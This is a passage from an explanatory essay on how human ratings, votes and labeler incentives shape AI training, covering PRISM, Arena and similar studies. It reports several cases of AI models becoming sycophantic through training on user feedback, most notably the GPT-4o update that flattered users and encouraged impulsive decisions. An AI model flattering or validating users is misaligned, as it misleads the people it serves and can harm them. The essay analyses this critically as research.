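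He proposes collecting separate labels for separate questions. People with medical knowledge could check a drug dose, a representative sample could say what is offensive, and the company could choose the model's tone. For politically divisive questions, such as whether a model should take a stance or decline to answer, he favors letting the public decide. This would be more expensive, and the company would still have to decide how much weight to give each answer. But each label would be easier to interpret, because the labeler would know whose standard she was applying.

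### What the labeler stands to gain

The pay and the prospect of more work give a labeler reasons of her own to pick one output over another. The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. A labeler dislikes outputs like A and would be sorry if future models wrote that way. Let e be the effect of a single pick on future models, s her stake in that effect, a the value to her of agreeing with the client who pays for the labels, and q the chance that the client prefers A. Her expected gain from picking A instead of B is

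e × s + a × (q − (1 − q))

If e is 0.000001, s is −10, a is 1 and q is 0.7, the first term is −0.00001 and the second is +0.4. So she does best to pick A, even though she cares ten times as much about how future models write as about agreeing with the client on one comparison. Her pick is a revealed preference of a kind, since she bears some of its results, but it shows that she wants to keep the work and expects the client to like A.

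Carson and Groves showed that even a slight chance of influence can make an honest vote worthwhile, but only if the vote has no other effect on what the voter is offered. A labeler's pick can affect whether she gets more work. This matters even if the client rarely checks her picks. If it checks one in 50, the second term falls to 0.008, which is still 800 times the first.

Many labelers probably don't calculate like this and just try to answer honestly. Participants in laboratory votes mostly voted for what they preferred, even when they had little to gain by it. In an anonymous survey, OpenAI's labelers generally said that they enjoyed the task and felt fairly paid, though only 19 replied, and unhappy labelers may have been less likely to reply.

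A third term in the formula could represent an honest labeler's satisfaction in giving a true answer. If that satisfaction is worth more than 0.4 to her, she will pick B whenever she thinks B is the right answer. But the right answer depends on the client's question. If the client asks which output would help the customer more, and she thinks A would, honesty requires her to pick A even though she dislikes it. Honesty makes her label a better judgment, but the label still doesn't show what she wants.

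Some people do seem to care what they teach a model. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account of the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even when it cost them a few dollars.

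These people acted as if their influence mattered, which the formula would not predict, given the tiny effect it implies. But they also behaved differently because they were training a model, so their choices were a poor guide to how they would otherwise play. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions mattered to the algorithm being trained. When individual decisions mattered less, people showed less concern for others in their choices, and the resulting algorithms favored more selfish decisions. This suggests that the sense of responsibility fades in large datasets. Neither experiment used paid labelers comparing text, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to them.

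### Paying for careful labels

A developer worried about careless labels can check them and pay for good ones, but it is hard to say what makes a label good. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that careful people can disagree about which of two answers is better, so there is often no correct label to compare with. Nor can the developer judge one labeler's work by the finished model's performance, which depends on many labelers.

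They model a careless labeler as one who flips a coin on some comparisons. Suppose careful people would split 70 to 30 on every pair. Two careful people would then agree 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a careful person and a coin-flipper would agree 50 percent of the time. An expert who checks 100 of a labeler's picks could easily confuse the two, because chance typically moves the number of agreements by about 5.

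Liu and colleagues propose checking whether a labeler is consistent with herself. Someone with unusual but settled views could pass this test and fail one that measures agreement with the expert. But a labeler who always picks the longer answer without reading it would also pass, so the test detects random choices better than other shortcuts.

They also compare two pay schemes, a fixed bonus for passing the check and pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Under either scheme, the developer does worse than if it could observe the labeler's effort directly, but the loss shrinks as it checks more picks. Checking four times as many picks cuts the loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a fixed bonus. The fixed bonus works less well because a more accurate check lets the labeler aim closer to the pass mark. If she is almost certain to pass,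 she can save some effort and still expect the bonus.

Some of the same researchers studied which comparisons to use for checking labelers' work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend hiding comparisons with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. A golden question should have a clear answer, because it would be arbitrary to fail a labeler on a comparison that divides people evenly. It should also look like the other comparisons, so that labelers can't save their attention for it. The researchers found suitable questions by selecting the comparisons that an existing reward model was most certain about. In most of the six datasets they examined, people's labels matched the model's predictions on more than 90 percent of the tenth of comparisons with the highest certainty.

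They then tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Some of the checks were golden questions, and others were obvious instructions such as "Please select the first option". People who got every golden question right were more accurate on the ordinary comparisons than people who missed at least one. The gap was smaller for the obvious instructions, so golden questions were better at identifying careful labelers.

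The method is biased because the reward model learned from earlier labels, so a bonus for matching it is partly a bonus for agreeing with earlier labelers. This does little harm when one answer is plainly better. But golden questions come from the comparisons people disagree about least, so a labeler's answers to them show little about how she handles comparisons where her own view could make a difference. If she can't tell which comparisons are golden, she also has a reason to give the expected answer every time.

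### Labelers who want to steer the model

Other labelers may care too much about the result. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study people who label dishonestly to pull the finished model toward their own views. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by doing this, which is the same idea as an incentive compatible survey question. They prove that two recent methods for combining the labels of people who disagree are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic labeler can in the worst case destroy almost all the benefit the group could have had from the model.

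As a simplified example of exaggeration, suppose five labelers want answers of 100, 100, 110, 120 and 200 words, and the developer trains the model to produce the average, 126. The fifth labeler can raise the average to 200, the length she wants, by labeling as if she wanted 570. Her labels would be consistent and would correctly show that she wants longer answers, but they would badly overstate how long. If the developer used the median instead, the target would be 110 whether or not she exaggerated.

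Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median method of this kind that also allows for uncertainty about each labeler's preferences. It comes close to removing the incentive to exaggerate, but only under extra assumptions about which behaviors the model can learn. They prove that without such assumptions, a fully strategyproof method must either always follow one particular labeler or always choose between the same two options. With five labelers, the resulting model could, in the worst case, give the group only a fifth of the benefit it could have had.

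These proofs show what labelers could do, not that anyone has done it. In the invented example, a labeler's stake would have to be 40,000 times as large to outweigh the value of agreeing with the client. A political activist or someone paid by a rival might have such a stake, and a labeler whose work nobody checks would need a much smaller one. Some labelers also have a lot of influence. Anthropic's 20 or so most prolific workers produced an average of about 4 percent of the data each. Closer checks would make it harder for a labeler to push her own cause, but they would also give honest labelers with unusual opinions more reason to hide those opinions.

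## PRISM: what people say they want, how they rate and what they do

In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, people judged answers to their own questions, whereas OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took a little over an hour. The sample included groups from the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

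Participants first filled in a survey about what they wanted from AI. They used sliders to rate how important it was for a model to be factual, safe, creative and so on, and they wrote instructions for an ideal model in their own words. They then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them and two about something people in their community disagreed on. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they could not see. They then continued the conversation with the model they had scored highest.

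### What a rating gets the rater

These participants were more like shoppers than OpenAI's contractors were, because they read the answers to their own questions. But they were also paid to complete a set number of conversations. Someone who brings up abortion because the task calls for a controversial subject may have no use for the answer.

The scores also had little effect on the participant. She had already read all four answers when she scored them, so her scores affected only which model she talked to next. Raising her favorite's score from 80 to 95 made no difference to her, and neither did reordering the other three.

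Kirk and colleagues call the scores "contextual preferences" to avoid misusing the economists' term "revealed preference". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyze the same scores in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* but call them revealed preferences. If a revealed preference requires a choice whose result the chooser gets, only the top score in each conversation comes close, and its only result for the participant was a few more minutes with one model.

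Unlike most collections of labels, PRISM records both what each person said they wanted in general and how they then scored particular answers, so researchers can check whether the two match.

### Do people reward what they say they value?

In the survey, participants rated helpfulness and factuality as most important, with averages of 90 and 89 out of 100. They rated a model reflecting their own values as least important, with an average of 54. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also gave higher scores to answers that had more of it. They used 29,347 scores from 1,396 participants and compared only answers to the same message, so that easy questions or generous raters could not create a false link between priorities and scores.

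The result depended on how they measured the attributes. They tried three ways:

| Measure of an attribute | How it works for "factual and informative" | Extra points from people who gave the attribute higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Counts numbers and capitalized words | 0.08 |
| A mix of 12 text features | Weights the features by how well they predict whether people find an answer factual | 0.42 |
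| Other people's impressions of the model | Averages how factual other participants found that model's answers | 0.93 |

The last column compares two people whose priority for the attribute differs by one standard deviation. It shows how many more points the person with the higher priority adds for a standard increase in the attribute. Only the first of the three figures is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

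The single text features probably failed because most of them were poor measures. For example, the count of numbers in an answer is a poor measure of factuality because an answer full of wrong dates also contains many numbers. Participants' own impressions of how factual an answer was were almost unrelated to this count and more closely related to the answer's length. A choice that doesn't match a stated preference contradicts it only if the feature measures what the person said they wanted. An analyst who used only these features could easily have concluded that people don't know what they want from AI.

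Other people's impressions are a better measure, but they describe a model in general rather than the answer on the screen. They also overlap heavily, since participants who found a model factual tended to find it helpful and creative too. Chen and colleagues checked for this overlap by pairing each priority with impressions of the wrong attribute, such as priority for safety with impressions of creativity. The average match fell from 0.93 to −0.06, so people seem to reward the specific things they say they value. But the effect is small, at less than one point on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues added the three-way comparison after writing their analysis plan, so it needs a test on new data.

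### Length, lists and refusals

The survey had no question about length, but length had the strongest link to the scores. An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, other things equal. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.93 points higher, and refusals or reminders that the model is only an AI with scores 2.14 points lower. Phrases that urge caution made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 on average.

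Longer answers may have scored well because they were more useful. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, and the median answer had 57. At that length, an extra sentence may be the one that answers the question. These results don't show whether the same people would prefer 1,000 words to 500.

Participants also commented on each conversation in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. These requests predicted how people scored length. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who had asked for shorter answers in all her other conversations would give about 6 points less for a standard increase in length, which roughly cancels the usual bonus. When they used only comments from earlier conversations, the link was weaker, at 3.5 points, but still clear. These estimates are rough because the rules used to find the requests missed about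 four in five of them. The relative importance people gave to the seven attributes in the survey did not predict how they scored length.

A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would therefore do better to ask about length than about helpfulness. This also affects how to read earlier work. In LiteraryTaste, a 2025 study that Chen and colleagues describe, 60 readers stated their tastes and each chose between 100 pairs of creative texts. Their stated tastes were of limited use in modelling their choices. The readers may have misjudged their own tastes, or the researchers' measures may have missed what the readers had in mind.

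### Thirteen more correct predictions in 10,000

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a participant would score higher. A simple model that treated everyone alike was right for 65.8 percent of pairs. They then added different kinds of information about the individual. Participants' comments on their other conversations helped most, raising accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Information about how much a participant preferred particular models gave the same estimated gain, but with more uncertainty. Adding the survey priorities did not help, and adding age, gender and other background information made predictions worse. Switching instead to a more flexible model that still treated everyone alike raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

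People differed, however. On the scale Chen and colleagues used for this analysis, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. A person one standard deviation above the average would have a weight of 0.40, and one standard deviation below, 0.06.

The typical participant had only six conversations. The researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of her conversations, and the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. When they simulated participants whose weights did differ by the estimated amounts, the correlations were about as low. The small gain from personal information is therefore stronger evidence that a developer can learn little about one person from six conversations than that people have much in common.

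### Answers without a preference behind them

All of this assumes that a participant has a preference and that her score reflects it, at least roughly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position*. Hausman similarly complained that respondents to contingent valuation surveys were inventing their answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen.

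A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. Many apparently had no settled view but answered anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for constructed preferences in 1995. For example, people may choose one gamble over another and then set a higher price on the one they rejected. They also respond differently to the same medical treatment depending on whether they are told that 90 percent of patients survive or that 10 percent die.

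A weak preference should be treated differently from no preference. If a labeler picks the blunt answer over the gentle one 75 percent of the time, depending on her mood and the subject, a reward model can reasonably learn that she weakly prefers bluntness. If she has no preference, there is nothing to learn from her label, and the developer should leave it out.

Repeating a question can expose either problem, but it misses a third, which is that labelers may interpret the same word differently. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Each could give the same answer every time, and their labels would still measure different things.

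### The same answer, scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in PRISM in which one person had scored two nearly identical items. In 136 of those pairs (19.9 percent), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They ran a similar test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful requests to an AI were from 0 to 100, and found gaps of at least 15 points in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 percent).

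Both figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs were identical answers to identical messages. In most of the others, the answers were worded differently, so the participant may have had a good reason to score one higher.

A robustness check in the same paper, using the same cutoffs, gives a much higher inconsistency rate for PRISM, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs. These pairs probably come from comparing different models' answers to the same message. Four answers make six pairs, so PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations would give about 48,000. If the pairs were formed this way, a participant who scored a good answer 80 and a bad one 30 would count as inconsistent. The 19.9 percent figure is therefore safer to use.

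The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests, which up to 100 people scored. In three pairs, both requests asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, one request was worse, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail. In 106 of the 240 cases that count as inconsistent, the person scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought people should.

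The three pairs with the same meaning provide more convincing evidence. In 16.7 percent of those cases, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request. By a stricter definition, which counts only gaps like these and clear reversals of the expected order, 11.6 percent of all PluriHarms cases were inconsistent.

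Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at the 44 PRISM pairs in which the message, the answer and the model were all the same. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. One participant, for example, gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, including a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what she had in mind. Four more pairs looked like mistakes, and one looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled.

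The 57 percent figure applies only to these 44 pairs, which the researchers chose because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and not to ratings in general. They don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the rate of inconsistency could be alarming (44 of 50 repeats, for example) or low (44 of 2,000). The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. They looked for non-attitudes where they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one score to another, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in that category.

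The paper presents the 44 pairs as a test of whether preferences are stable over time, but many of the repeats may have appeared on the same screen. Some messages, such as "Do you want to change the topic?", make sense only in the middle of a conversation. After the first turn, PRISM showed participants two answers from one model, which were probably sometimes identical. A participant who saw the same reply twice might mark one down as redundant or move only one slider. Several published examples include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if the sliders started in the middle.

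A person's scores can change without changing which answer she picks. Suppose someone scores A at 90 and B at 60 on Monday, then A at 70 and B at 40 on Tuesday. Both scores fell by 20 points, but she prefers A on both days, so a reward model trained only on her picks would learn the same thing each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between concrete answers probably reflect stable preferences. They are more worried about value-laden questions, where a small shift in what comes to mind could change the pick as well as the score.

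### Which raters a filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. To measure consistency, they sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then divided how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied in random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores within a theme were as scattered as a random selection, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent.

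The filter kept only people with a ratio below the median, so it removed half the raters. The researchers then simulated votes by panels of five drawn from the remaining raters and compared the verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. They count 17 flipped verdicts but don't say how many requests they tested, so the 18.6 percent is hard to check.

The people who passed the filter were also stricter, with harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts too lenient, at least in this dataset. But some of the difference could come from the formula.

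Someone who gives 100 to everything troubling and 0 to everything harmless automatically looks consistent. Scoring everything close to 100 doesn't have the same effect, because her scores then vary as little in random sets as they do within themes. In an invented example, four fifths of the requests belong to harm themes and the rest are harmless. Ann gives every request in the themes 100 and every harmless one 0, so her scores don't vary within a theme and her ratio is 0. Beth also gives the harmless requests 0, but within each theme she gives the milder half 50 and the more serious half 100. The variance of her scores is 625 within a theme and 1,400 overall, a ratio of about 0.45.

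Beth looks less consistent only because she distinguishes mild harms from serious ones. Ann's average score is 80 and Beth's is 60, so a filter that keeps Ann and removes Beth makes the panel stricter. Nobody has shown that this explains the PluriHarms result. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not which panel was right.

Repeating some of the questions would be a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing labelers 5 to 8 percent of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would cost $250. If the developer repeated comparisons instead of scores and kept both the matching and the mismatched answers, it would learn how often people change their picks, which the 44 PRISM cases can't show.

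### Bringing the participants back

Two years after PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, for *PRISM-X*. Participants saw the instructions for an ideal model that they had written in 2023, and 92 percent agreed that these still represented what they wanted. Nearly half edited the text when invited to, but mostly in small ways. This is an easier test than Converse's, because his respondents had to answer again without seeing their earlier answers.

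The participants then talked to four models from Meta's Llama family side by side, without knowing which was which. The base model had no extra training. The pooled model had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The personalized model had similar training but also learned a separate adjustment for each participant. The prompted model had no extra training but received a description of the participant, such as her age or a summary of her preferences.

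In each of four conversations, participants picked their favorite opening answer and then talked to all the models for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models and scored them from 0 to 100. They also stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each, up to $10.

| Model | Share of first picks | Score compared with the base model | Weekly bid compared with the base model |
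|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The models ranked in the same order on all three measures. The personalized model scored only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled model, so most of its advantage over the base model came from training on everyone's ratings. Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they tried to predict scores, but both studies rely on the same short PRISM histories.

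For individual participants, the measures agreed less well. The model with the highest score also had the highest bid 72.3 percent of the time. The model at the top of a participant's ranking also had their highest score 68.8 percent of the time, even though they gave both within the same few minutes. Random picks among four models would have matched about 25 percent of the time.

Kirk and colleagues also recorded what participants did, including which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The favorite implied by this behavior matched the favorite from the explicit measures only about 30 to 39 percent of the time.

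### When two hypothetical answers agree

The agreement between scores and bids shows that most people weren't answering at random. It is much weaker evidence that either measure predicts what they would buy or use. Each participant gave scores and bids in the same session about the same conversations. The easiest way to come up with a bid is to turn the score into dollars, so both may express the same opinion.

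Two measures can also agree because they share an error. If a model's flattery puts someone in a good mood, she may score the model higher and bid more for it, even if she would tire of it by the end of the week. The two Alaska surveys produced almost the same estimate, but they had the same weakness.

The bids followed the format of a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, which gives people a reason to bid honestly when the sale is real. Suppose a week with a model is worth $4 to a participant. She bids, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price. Otherwise she buys nothing. If she bids $6 and the price is $5, she pays $5 for something worth $4 to her. If she bids $2 and the price is $3, she misses a bargain. Her best bid is therefore $4. In PRISM-X nobody had to buy anything, so participants lost nothing by misstating their bids,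 and hypothetical bias could have affected the amounts. As with the fair-trade coffee, it could also have changed the order of the models, if people exaggerate more for a model that seems warm or impressive.

Participants' actions are hard to interpret too, so they are not a clear test of the scores. The researchers had asked participants to talk to every model for long enough to form an opinion, so participants sent some messages only to meet that request. A person may also write more to a model because it misunderstood her, or less because its first answer was all she needed. The low agreement shows that writing to a model is different from scoring it highly, but it doesn't show which is closer to what the person wants.

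Kirk and colleagues describe preference judgments as "cheap" and call for studies with real stakes. They could run the same auction with real subscriptions, or give each participant one model to use for a week and make her more likely to get her top choice. Her choice would then be a revealed preference. It would show which model she wanted to use after a short conversation, though she might think differently after a week.

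### What the training picked up

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also had another AI model grade the answers for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The two models with extra training on people's scores were 0.50 points more sycophantic than the other two, meaning they agreed too readily, flattered more and avoided disagreement. They were also 0.63 points more inclined to act like a friend, and their answers were longer and more specific.

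Participants gave higher scores to answers with these traits. Among answers of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a score about 2.3 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a score about 4.9 points higher. Multiplying these figures by the differences between the models suggests that sycophancy could account for about one point of the trained models' four-to-six-point advantage, and specificity for about two. These estimates are rough because the study did not vary the traits one at a time.

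Specific answers are probably good for users as well as popular with them. It is less clear whether flattery is good for them. A participant who enjoyed having a model agree with her and gave it 90 instead of 85 may have reported her reaction accurately, but her score would not show whether the agreement did her any good. A model trained on scores like hers would learn to agree more.

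## User votes, thumbs-up ratings and engagement in live products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the new model agreed with users too readily. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' reactions. This suggests that such reactions may not be better evidence of what people want than paid labelers' judgments, even though most users, unlike labelers, presumably came with questions of their own.

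### Thumbs-up ratings as a reward

The April update changed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users, and chooses how much weight to give each. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

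Suppose an honest answer gets 8 points from the main reward and 5 from the thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the thumbs ratings have 20 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each moved 20 percent of the weight from the main reward to the thumbs ratings would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would reverse the result.

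OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, the company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release checks didn't include a test for it. The company chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

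The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs ratings. If training makes a model more flattering and flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings, the model will do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company was worried about users' mental health and emotional reliance on the model. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

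In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its expert testers, and block a release over bad behavior even when A/B tests looked good.

Neither account establishes what caused the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and lists changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data as possible contributors. It doesn't give the weight of the thumbs ratings or compare the update with a version trained without them. According to the first account, OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so it is unclear how much of their role was new in April. The ratings plausibly made the model more sycophantic, but they may not have been the main cause.

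User feedback also helped reveal the problem, since it was part of what OpenAI monitored over the weekend. The company doesn't explain how this feedback differed from the approval in the A/B test.

### What a thumbs-up records

The person who rates an answer is usually the one who asked for it, so she doesn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. But her rating won't change the answer she already has. It might slightly affect a later model, along with millions of other people's ratings.

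Users of a live product aren't paid to rate responses, so they have no client to please and little reason to lie, but they also have little reason to think hard about a rating or to give one at all. Those who do rate may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and a developer who sees only their ratings doesn't know what everyone else thought.

A user may rate an answer before she knows how good it was. Suppose a tenant asks whether to send her landlord an angry letter. The model calls the letter brave, so she gives a thumbs-up and sends it. A week later the landlord refuses to renew her lease. Her rating was an honest reaction to the answer, but she might have rated it differently after the landlord's reply. Asking her again a month later would be a better check, though an imperfect one, because she might never learn that a calmer letter would have worked.

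### Voting on two anonymous answers

Visitors to Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, write a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count toward its public rankings. Arena calculates the rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula, using a score for each model where a reward model uses a score for each output.

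Like PRISM's participants, Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests. But voters have already read both answers and can use either one, so they may vote for one and use the other. For example, a voter could choose the funnier of two recipes but cook from the other.

If a user continues the conversation after voting, the site again picks two models and gives both the winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports that about 70 percent of votes were the first in a session. For every 70 sessions with a vote, at most 30 had a second, so most had only one.

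Votes also affect other people. In February 2026 Arena introduced Max, a system that uses more than 5 million votes to choose which model answers each request. Max later became the default in the site's ordinary chat. In October, Arena described training image models on 5 million votes. A voter could eventually benefit from her own vote, but only as one of millions.

### Length, formatting and tone

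In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the organization that then ran the site, published rankings adjusted for style. The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + g × z)))

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, and g measures how much voters favor longer answers. The length difference, z, is the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, divided by their combined length. An extra 20 words gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words.

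Suppose A's answers are always twice as long as B's and win 60 percent of the votes. Without the adjustment, A scores about 0.41 (ln 1.5) higher than B. If g is 0.9, length accounts for 0.30 of that gap and leaves 0.11, so A would win only about 53 percent of votes if the answers were equally long. Arena estimates g and the scores together from votes on many models whose answers vary in length.

Li and colleagues also adjusted for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

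As in PRISM, longer answers may have done well partly because they were more useful, so the adjustment could remove some credit for real quality as well as for padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomized experiments, in which researchers could vary length while keeping the content as similar as possible.

In a later analysis, Arena used a language model to label the tone of each answer and found that votes also varied with tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them for fun. Very positive answers may also be better in other ways, so these results don't prove that users were voting for the tone itself.

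People seem to favor long answers even when their choice affects the rest of the conversation. In Showdown, a ranking by the data company Scale AI, users talk to a model of their choice and occasionally see a second answer from another model. They can decline the comparison before seeing either answer, and the conversation continues from the one they pick. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won only 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival, and 67 percent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. They may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thought, or the slower models may have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

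### How Arena counts votes in 2026

Arena still adjusts for style, but not in the same way for every kind of request. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it moved its search rankings to the plain Bradley-Terry formula in August 2025 while it studied how style affects votes on search answers. The site also limits repeated requests, discards votes from people with abnormal voting patterns, and removes conversations in which someone tried to find out a model's name.

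Since May 2026, Arena's rankings have included votes from people who had come to talk to a single model. Arena turned 10 percent of these conversations into comparisons. This brought in longer and harder requests, but it also introduced biases toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both.

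Companies can test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and then publish one. If they choose the version with the most votes, its score will probably be too high, because some of its lead will be luck. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score stays provisional until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes correct for luck, but they don't remove an advantage the version gained because voters like a cheerful tone.

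Arena's voters are unpaid, so they don't have a paid labeler's incentive to guess what a client wants. A fan of one company could try to recognize its model and vote for it, which is one reason Arena hides the models' names. Otherwise, voters have little to gain from voting dishonestly or carefully. For example, someone who asks for code can vote for the answer that looks tidier without running either program.

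What people do with answers could provide an outside check on their votes. Arena has begun to collect such evidence for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools. In June 2026 it launched an agent ranking that doesn't use votes between two answers. The ranking originally combined users' approval of the finished task, their praise and complaints, whether they accepted the agent's corrections, and two kinds of technical error.

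These measures can mislead as well. The correction measure originally recorded only how well a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena changed it in September 2026 to reward getting things right the first time. Praise, like a thumbs-up, may come before the user finds the bug in a program.

### The Twitter feed that users said they wanted

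A social media company has far more clicks than survey answers, and a click reflects a choice to spend time on something. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ordered posts partly by predicting whether a user would reply to, share or linger on them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether this engagement-based feed showed people what they said they wanted.

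Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during the collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they answered questions about its politics and emotions and about their own reactions, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

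The table shows how the tweets from the engagement feed differed from those in the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
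| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

By users' own account, Twitter's engagement feed did slightly better than the chronological feed overall, but worse on politics. Milli and colleagues contrast this with Twitter's internal experiments, in which the engagement feed increased the time people spent on the site.

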